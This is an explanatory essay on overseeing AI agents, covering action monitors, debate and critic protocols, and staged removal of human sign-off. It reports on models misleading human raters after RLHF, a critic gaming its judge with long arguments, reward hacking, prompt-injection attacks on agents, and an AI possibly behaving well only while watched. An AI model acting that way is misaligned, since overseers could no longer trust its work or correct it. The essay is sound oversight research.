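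Even when a command reaches the monitor, its text may not show what it will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but what it deletes depends on instructions stored in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called Caper, built to deal with this problem. Caper saves the current state of an isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

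Wu and colleagues tested it on 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work would cause harm. In another 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of these had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command.

| | No approver | Auto mode | Caper inside Claude Code | Caper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in the 682 tasks | 19.7% | 14.8% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
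| Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | 71.6% | 62.7% | 6.9% | 7.8% |
| Harmless twins blocked | – | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same monitor model. Neither the agent model nor the monitor model was Anthropic's, so the auto mode figures don't describe the product as Anthropic sells it.

In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with a standard command, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the monitor blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that updated the database.

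Making a monitor stricter is a poor substitute for giving it a report of effects. Without the report, Caper's model allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When the model had to predict the effects itself, it allowed harm in 3.9% of the hidden-harm tasks but still blocked 61.8% of the twins. A monitor also has to be good enough to use the report. With a weaker model, the report greatly reduced false alarms but did not reduce harm.

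Caper can undo only what happens inside the workspace, so a company could use it to rehearse a change to a database but not the release of a new pesticide.

### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's Codex runs by default in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment in which it can edit certain folders and run local commands but cannot reach the network. In the Auto-review mode that OpenAI released in April 2026, a second Codex agent reviews only the actions that would cross this boundary. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, whereas manual approval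 would have sent users all 720 requests.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives more than auto mode's monitor does, including the agent's visible messages and the results of earlier actions. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. It could therefore find out where the name abc123 came from, but it is also more exposed to misleading text. Codex interrupts the work after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry, which the reviewer may still refuse.

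On synthetic tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those caused by planted instructions. The 99.3% figure drops to 90.2% when it includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues judged many of the misses too minor to block. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. Some of the 0.9% it refused may have been correct refusals, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

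These results don't show which company's monitor is better. The 90.3% figure comes from synthetic cases, while auto mode's 83% comes from real ones. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms they tested would occur inside its sandbox and never reach the reviewer.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison of its auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review, in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. With permission checks off, the success rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the agent itself. Auto-review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has since released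 a new version of Auto-review.

### The case for going further

One argument for giving monitors more authority is that people are inattentive, as when 1,053 testers missed most dangerous commands. Another is that a human approver falls further behind as AI improves, whereas a developer can replace a monitor with a better model. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted. They want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could be possible as early as late 2026. They also say that Auto-review is not a security guarantee and isn't meant to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions.

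*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a monitor called "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. It would form competing theories to explain what it observes, weigh them by the evidence, and answer questions with probabilities. When an agent proposed an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a simple rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold set by people.

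Suppose an agent proposes a new setting for a water company's pumps. One theory, to which the system assigns a 95% probability, gives a 0.01% chance of a burst main. Another, assigned 5%, gives a 10% chance. The overall chance is about 0.51% (0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10%). With a threshold of 0.1%, the rule blocks the new setting, although a system that used only the more likely theory would have allowed it.

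This arrangement lets people decide how much risk to accept, which they may be well placed to do. If a good change is worth $1,000 and a bad one costs $20,000, it makes sense to block any change with more than about a 4.8% chance of being bad (1,000 ÷ 21,000). If a bad one costs $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%. People would also have to consider how many actions the agent takes, because a thousand independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of harm, have a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

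However, people can set a sensible threshold only if they can trust the estimates. As with the risk scores discussed earlier, they could check the estimates against past results for familiar actions, but not for new kinds of action or for a disaster with an estimated chance of one in a million. They would also have to define harm, which is as difficult here as in a formal specification. A system without goals would have no reason to favour the agent it judges, but it could still make the same mistakes.

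### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. One way to measure this, *error consistency*, compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses were unrelated, both would catch 81% of the bad actions and both would miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.5. Both monitors then miss 5.5% of the bad actions instead of 1%, and the second monitor catches less than half of those the first one misses.

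Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure and applied it to 130 language models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers also had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers were correct. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and accuracy alone did not explain this. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

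These results are correlations and measure similarity on multiple-choice questions, but later work has found similar patterns. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of AI judge still make correlated errors. According to *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (2026), Kohli found that nine AI judges together carried about as much independent information as two.

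Using several monitors can still help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work by Verga and colleagues in which a jury of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge on several benchmarks. A jury can average out errors its members make separately, but it can't correct an error they all make.

A better reply is that a monitor often has an easier job than the agent. It can recognise that a command deletes a database without knowing how to design one. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent rather than danger. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that giving the monitor different evidence may help more than buying the monitor from a different company. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) finds that an AI judge misses defects when it can't see the evidence for them, and recommends checking repairs with an instrument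 outside the loop between judge and model.

This reply is weaker for superhuman outputs. To decide whether a new bridge design is sound, a monitor has to do much of the reasoning that produced it. That is closer to what Goel and colleagues' judges did than to noticing a deleted database. Shi and colleagues found that people's mistakes overlap less with an AI's, but people may not understand the design at all.

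### Who approves the monitor

If an AI monitor approves the agent's actions, someone still has to approve the monitor. If a second monitor does that, someone has to approve the second monitor too.

In practice, the chain can end with people, because they can approve each version of a monitor once instead of approving every action. They can do this by testing the monitor on actions they already know to be good or bad. An engineer who would tire after fifty approval prompts can spend a week designing such a test. If the monitor caught all of 3,000 varied bad actions, she could be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 similar ones.

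That may be enough for a company's ordinary software, but not where a single miss could be catastrophic. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Confirming that by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure. The engineer also can't include a harm that nobody knows how to recognise.

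Barrett and colleagues reviewed a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of the argument assumed that AI working inside the company would be overseen at least as effectively as human employees are. One of the reviewers' objections was that AI may help write the monitors, tests and logs later used to oversee AI. This would create "a circular dependence", and the oversight would no longer be an independent safeguard.

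They offer this as an argument and report no case of it happening, but the premise is realistic. Claude already writes most of the Claude Code team's code, and auto mode is part of Claude Code.

A check written by an AI can still be sound if the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. Claude wrote the proof checker con-leche, for example, and Lean's official kernel helped to verify it. Nothing equivalent exists for a monitor that judges what a user meant. The nearest substitutes are tests by outsiders, such as Apollo's, and published designs. OpenAI makes Auto-review's code and default policy public, so anyone can look for faults in them. A company can also have people write the test cases, and can store the logs where no agent can change them. These measures address the tools around the monitor, but not the blind spots it shares with the agent.

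In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor that passed its tests last year may therefore do worse with this year's agent. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify how long it remains valid and which changes would invalidate it. A new Claude model should probably count as such a change for auto mode, since the 17% measured in March describes one model judging the actions of the Claude agents then in use.

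## Adversarial critics that help a person judge

A human approver working alone often misses errors in an output, and a monitor that decides without her may miss the same errors as the agent. Some researchers would leave the decision with the approver but show her arguments from both sides. One AI argues for the output, a *critic* argues against it, and she decides the narrow point on which they disagree.

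*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a critic might help a person judge a code change too large to read. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic objects to one step, which relies on a library, and the coding AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The approver can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the change.

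### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI on questions that people can't judge directly. Two copies of a model compete in a zero-sum game. Each answers the same question, they take turns making short statements, and then a person decides which copy gave the most useful true information. Training on these decisions should teach the model to give answers that survive attack by an equally capable opponent, and after training it can answer without a debate. An organisation could also hold a debate whenever somebody has to sign off on an output.

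Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice, one of the debaters, proposes Alaska. Bob, the other, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so at this point the judge would choose Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins.

Irving and colleagues argue that the person doesn't need to compare beaches, prices or weather herself, because each debater had a strong incentive to raise the best objection it could find. They compare this to the board game Go, where a novice can't judge a champion's move but can count the score after two champions have played the game out.

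A debate can also shrink a claim that is far too big to check. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. Bob asks her to split her total between the two halves of the range. At least one of her new figures must be wrong, so he picks that half and asks her to split it again:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
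|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge now has to check only one number. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. If the range went up to a million, they would reach a single number after about 20 steps.

### What the theory promises and assumes

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. Working alone, a judge who can do only quick calculations can answer only questions that can be solved quickly. If one AI gives her evidence, she can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs debate perfectly before her, she can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. This class includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

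The proof assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power who always find the best argument. It doesn't show that training would produce such debaters. Irving and colleagues write that the approach rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that only experiments can establish whether this is true in a particular setting.

Many people would guess that 91 is prime, and a judge who made that mistake in the last step would accept a false count for the entire range. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human error. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly, so an organisation would have to measure both rates.

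Irving and colleagues also worry that people may believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to understand the debate. In one of their examples, the debaters discuss a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. They agree on three statements about objects called functors and disagree about a fourth. If the fourth follows logically from the other three, the judge may be able to see that without knowing what a functor is, but the debaters first have to reach a step that simple.

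Irving and colleagues ran a small test with a program as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer during the game, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%. An approver should probably also make both sides commit to a specific claim.

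### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range contained the error. Sometimes a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't tell where the error is.

Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test reveals that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which could take an impossible amount of computing. If he challenges the wrong range, he loses. (The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but most arguments have no such test.)

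This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Alice can create it with little effort because she doesn't need to know where her error is. Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in OpenAI's experiments with human debaters.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers an earlier solution, in which the honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing even if the dishonest one uses far more. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could judge. For a code change, they would have to document how and why every piece works, which gives up much of the benefit of focusing on one disputed line.

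In the newer proposal, *prover-estimator debate*, Alice (the prover) still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob (the estimator) no longer has to find the false one. He only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then has to choose a claim whose probability he got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that one of the ten claims is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one. That is enough to reject Alice's conclusion. To win, she would have to show that one of his probabilities is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she divides one range into ten smaller ones, he can give each a 1% chance of containing the factor. A person still judges the last small claim, but by then Bob's estimate is so close to correct that Alice gains almost nothing.

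Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover without using much more computation. But each round can contain only a few claims, because the bound on the estimator's computation rises about eightfold with each added claim.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Even if a sixth of all the studies are worthless, the drug's supporters still have at least as many studies as its critics. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%. A conclusion that depends on all 100 of its steps is much more fragile, because a 1% chance of error in each step could mean that at least one step is always wrong.

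When every practical way of dividing up an argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument even if it is correct. This produces more false alarms in return for missing fewer flawed arguments. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable in this way, but a proof checker can handle those. The problem is more worrying for long engineering arguments that nobody can formalise. The theory is also still changing. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version by changing the definition of stability.

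### How well people judge debates

Many early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a story the judge hadn't read, and the debate helped the judge. That same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and found little or no benefit. A critic who quotes a hidden passage may therefore help the judge mainly by finding evidence. The person approving a superhuman output may have all the evidence and still not understand it.

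Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. Consultancy resembles ordinary sign-off, where the approver hears only from the system that made the proposal. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy. People with sceptical views improved with both methods, and the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance.

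The newest experiment used topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people, selected so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. The share of judges who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

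This is encouraging, but a coin toss would have been right half the time. The percentages imply that that debate group had only about 92 people, too few to establish that 57.6% is better than chance. The debate led many of them to drop a false belief, but the group may still have done little better than guessing.

Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues reanalysed the answers as group votes, giving confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate made no difference (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Among people who judged debates alone or in discussion groups, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of answers were that confident, so an organisation that acted only on confident verdicts would have to leave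 most disputes unresolved.

### When the debaters are far ahead of the judge

The gap between debater and judge will probably grow as AI improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of such a gap by having language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tried to catch or resist an opponent. They measured strength with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 91% of their games.

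With an opponent 400 points stronger overall, the estimated chance of successful oversight was:

| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate: decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: find the hidden traitor in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code: spot a fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame: stop an AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

Debate appears to do best by far, but a judge choosing at random would score 50% in that game and almost nothing in the others. The estimates also assume the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Success falls further as the gap widens.

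One hopeful result came from a set of questions about common misconceptions, where stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge and stronger judges were more accurate. In the backdoor game, stronger models won more often because more of their planted faults worked, not because they hid them better. But Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that learned deception in training might be better at it.

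Replacing the person with a weaker AI judge doesn't reliably help. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate than small ones. When all the judges on a panel were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. On panels with different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

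Some of this may come from making the debaters oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers look for the *crux*, the premise or step that caused their disagreement. Either adviser could change its answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But when both advisers settle on the same wrong answer, the judge almost always accepts it. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers are generally honest, so their method is better suited to a capable AI that makes mistakes than to one trying to win approval for bad work.

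### One critic instead of a debate

Most of the benefit of a debate may come from its first objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of AI models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three pairs, where it cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected hardly any more right ones. Later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

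The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic and took the objection largely on trust. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. A tired human approver could easily trust a critic in the same way.

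In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI trained a single critic, CriticGPT, to point out subtle faults that contractors had planted in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these faults than other contractors did, although these professional reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues add that some people could surely have outperformed it.

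In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that somebody could get past this check by giving another folder a similar name. An approver might never have thought of that, but after reading the objection she can see that "/safedir2" would pass.

AI critics also flag things that aren't wrong. CriticGPT reported nonexistent faults and trivial ones much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its comments, and could delete or add to them, made fewer false and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but they found no more of the serious problems.

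OpenAI then ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who could see its comments gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24% of cases. Without the comments, second reviewers did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group contained only answers CriticGPT had flagged, but it is still strong evidence that a critic can direct a person's attention to faults she would otherwise miss.

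McAleese and colleagues tested short pieces of code, and today's models are much better at both writing and critiquing code. The division of work they found may well hold longer than the error rates.

### Training that rewards persuasion

A proposer trained on people's approval can learn to make its faults harder to see, which makes a critic more necessary. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

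People approved more of the models' output after training, although it was hardly more correct. On one version of the reading task, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. On the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

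These figures may not be reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs might explain much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

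Other evidence supports the view that this incentive exists. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave their top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers in a shopping test, a 48% increase. All four kinds of misleading language the study measured also became more common.

The clearest demonstration uses mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model to win the approval of a weaker Gemini judge. The model improved at first, but as training went on, the judge approved more of its solutions while fewer of them were correct.

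Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to write solutions and to criticise them. With the critic present, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the model largely kept its gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. The improvement at the peak is modest, but preventing the decline matters more, because on a task without an answer key developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there.

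The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early runs its objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. A limit like that also stops the critic from explaining a complicated fault properly, which could be a serious drawback with superhuman outputs. The judge was an AI, so a critic trained to persuade people might exploit different weaknesses.

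### What the person's verdict still adds

If critics find the faults, an approver can still improve the result by throwing out their bad objections. Take the engineer from the approval inequality, who reviews changes of which 2% are bad, each good change being worth $1,000. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of the bad changes and 30% of the good ones. She reads only the changes it objects to, at $100 each, and upholds 90% of the correct objections and 20% of the mistaken ones. Ignoring the cost of running the critic, the average gain per change over accepting everything is:

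| | Bad changes blocked | Good changes blocked | Gain if a bad change costs $20,000 | Gain if it costs $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 60% | 5% | $91 | $1,651 |
| Critic alone | 80% | 30% | $26 | $2,106 |
| Engineer rules on the critic's objections | 72% | 6% | $198 | $2,070 |

The engineer and the critic together do far better than either alone with the smaller harm, even though she overrules some correct objections. With the larger harm, the company should let every objection stand, but it might still ask her to rule on the less serious ones.

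All of this depends on whether she can tell a good objection from a bad one. If she upheld half of the good objections and half of the bad ones, then compared with accepting every change, the company would lose $18 per change with the smaller harm and gain $1,022 with the larger harm. That gain is about half of what it would get by letting every objection stand. The "/safedir" objection was easy to judge once she had read it. The debates about mirror life and similar topics seem to have been much harder, and Shi and colleagues found that AI assistance can also lead people to abandon correct judgements. An organisation could measure her ability by giving her a mix of objections it knows to be right or wrong.

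The human judge's verdict is most useful when a dispute depends on what she wants. In the holiday debate, neither Alice nor Bob can settle whether she would rather be warm in Bali or see Alaska.

However, a human judge can rule only on disputes that the critic raises. The critic may make the same mistake as the proposer, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. If the critic raises no objection to a superhuman output, the judge's sign-off can authorise the output but adds almost no evidence that it is sound.

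## Ending sign-off in stages, or limiting AI to what people can check

When human approvers add little evidence, an organisation can either stop requiring sign-off once the AI has a good enough record, or keep requiring it and refuse any AI work that nobody can check.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is trying the gradual route in medicine. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician's part in it shrinks as the number of patients grows:

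| Patients | What the physician does | Highest plausible error rate at the end, if she has found no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| 101–500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| From 501 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column uses a statistical rule of thumb. After n correct prescriptions in a row, one can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is no higher than about 3/n. An AI that gets each patient wrong with probability p, independently of the others, gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For example, an AI that was wrong 3% of the time would get 100 in a row right only about 5% of the time, so 100 correct prescriptions put the upper limit on its error rate at about 3%. A single error would raise the limit to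 about 4.7% after 100 patients, or 0.95% after 500.

Some bad systems will pass by luck. If 40 companies each entered an AI that was wrong 3% of the time, about two would get through the first 100 patients without an error. A company that could revise its system and try again after each failure would have more chances to pass by luck.

From the 101st patient, the physician still sees every decision but can no longer veto it. If the true error rate were 3%, about 12 of the next 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before she reviewed it. That risk seems reasonable for acne cream, which a patient can stop using, but this would be a poor way to test an AI that plans heart operations.

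Weekly samples are good at catching a sudden decline but poor at catching rare errors. Say the AI treats 500 patients a week and the physician checks 50 of them. If its error rate jumped to 2%, she would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in the first week. At 0.1%, seeing one would take about 20 weeks on average, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription.

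It also matters what the state counts when it reduces review in stages. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and that reviewers then sample about 10% at random.

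Across all the drugs together, 1,250 correct renewals would put an upper limit of 0.24% on the average error rate, but that is only six or seven renewals per drug. An AI that mishandled one drug a third of the time would still have a 6% chance of getting all seven of its renewals right. Counting 250 correct renewals within each class would put the limit for that class at about 1.2%, although the AI could still have a much higher error rate on one unusual drug in the class.

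### How long the record has to be

The approval inequality can be used to decide when sign-off should end. For the engineer who catches 60% of bad software changes, each of which would cause $20,000 of harm, review costs more than it saves once fewer than about 1.2% of changes are bad. If reviewers could recognise every fault, finding none in about 240 changes would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this threshold.

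If a bad change would instead cost $20 million, her review would be worth paying for until fewer than one change in 80,000 was bad. Showing that the rate was that low would take about 240,000 changes without a bad one. A fixed schedule of 100 and 500 cases may therefore be far too short for one use and needlessly long for another.

Even a perfect record would address only one purpose of sign-off, which is catching errors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Doctronic pilot set off a debate about whether doctors should be able to veto the AI, and that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quotes a principle of "doctor, not device". But once physicians review only a sample of the renewals, most patients get theirs without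 a doctor's decision. A low error rate won't persuade someone who thinks patients are owed a human decision.

### Why a clean record means less for superhuman work

The 3/n rule assumes that the reviewer recognises an error when she sees one. If she recognises only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3/(nd). After 500 cases with no reported errors, the true error rate could be as high as:

| Share of errors the reviewer recognises | Highest plausible error rate |
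|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 1% |
| 13.6% (the testers in Anthropic's experiment) | 4.4% |
| 0% | No limit |

A physician can usually tell whether an acne prescription is sensible. An approver of superhuman outputs may be close to the bottom row without knowing it, because nobody can measure d without being able to identify the errors. A long run of approvals would then look the same as a good record. By contrast, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it could point to planted commands that people already knew were dangerous.

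Outcomes can sometimes replace the reviewer's judgement. People can check an AI's forecast of electricity demand against actual demand a day later, without understanding how the AI made it. Ending sign-off in stages could work well for such outputs, however superhuman the method. It works badly for a new dam design, because a mistake may not show for 30 years, and the first sign of it may be a flood.

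A short track record cannot rule out rare disasters, even if everybody would recognise one. A system that causes a disaster in one of every 10,000 cases has a 95% chance of getting through its first 500 without any, which would give it the same record as a system that never causes one. An organisation that waited for a longer record would expose people to the risk while it gathered the evidence.

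The rule also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones, which becomes less likely as people find new uses for an AI. If 10% of next year's cases are a new kind that the AI gets wrong 20% of the time, those cases alone produce an overall error rate of 2%, more than three times the limit that 500 clean cases seemed to establish. A new version of the model can also raise the error rate on familiar cases. A system that could tell when people were reviewing its work might behave well until they stopped, in which case a longer trial would not help.

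An organisation can manage some of this by restarting the count for each new model and each new kind of case, and by sending unfamiliar cases to a person, as Doctronic's system does when it finds a possible problem with a renewal. But someone has to notice that a case is of a new kind, and with a superhuman output the important difference may lie in the part that nobody understands.

### A limit on the AI itself

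In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman instead propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they support building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

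Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair description of the current text, though a proposal to negotiate a standard can't be expected to contain the finished standard.

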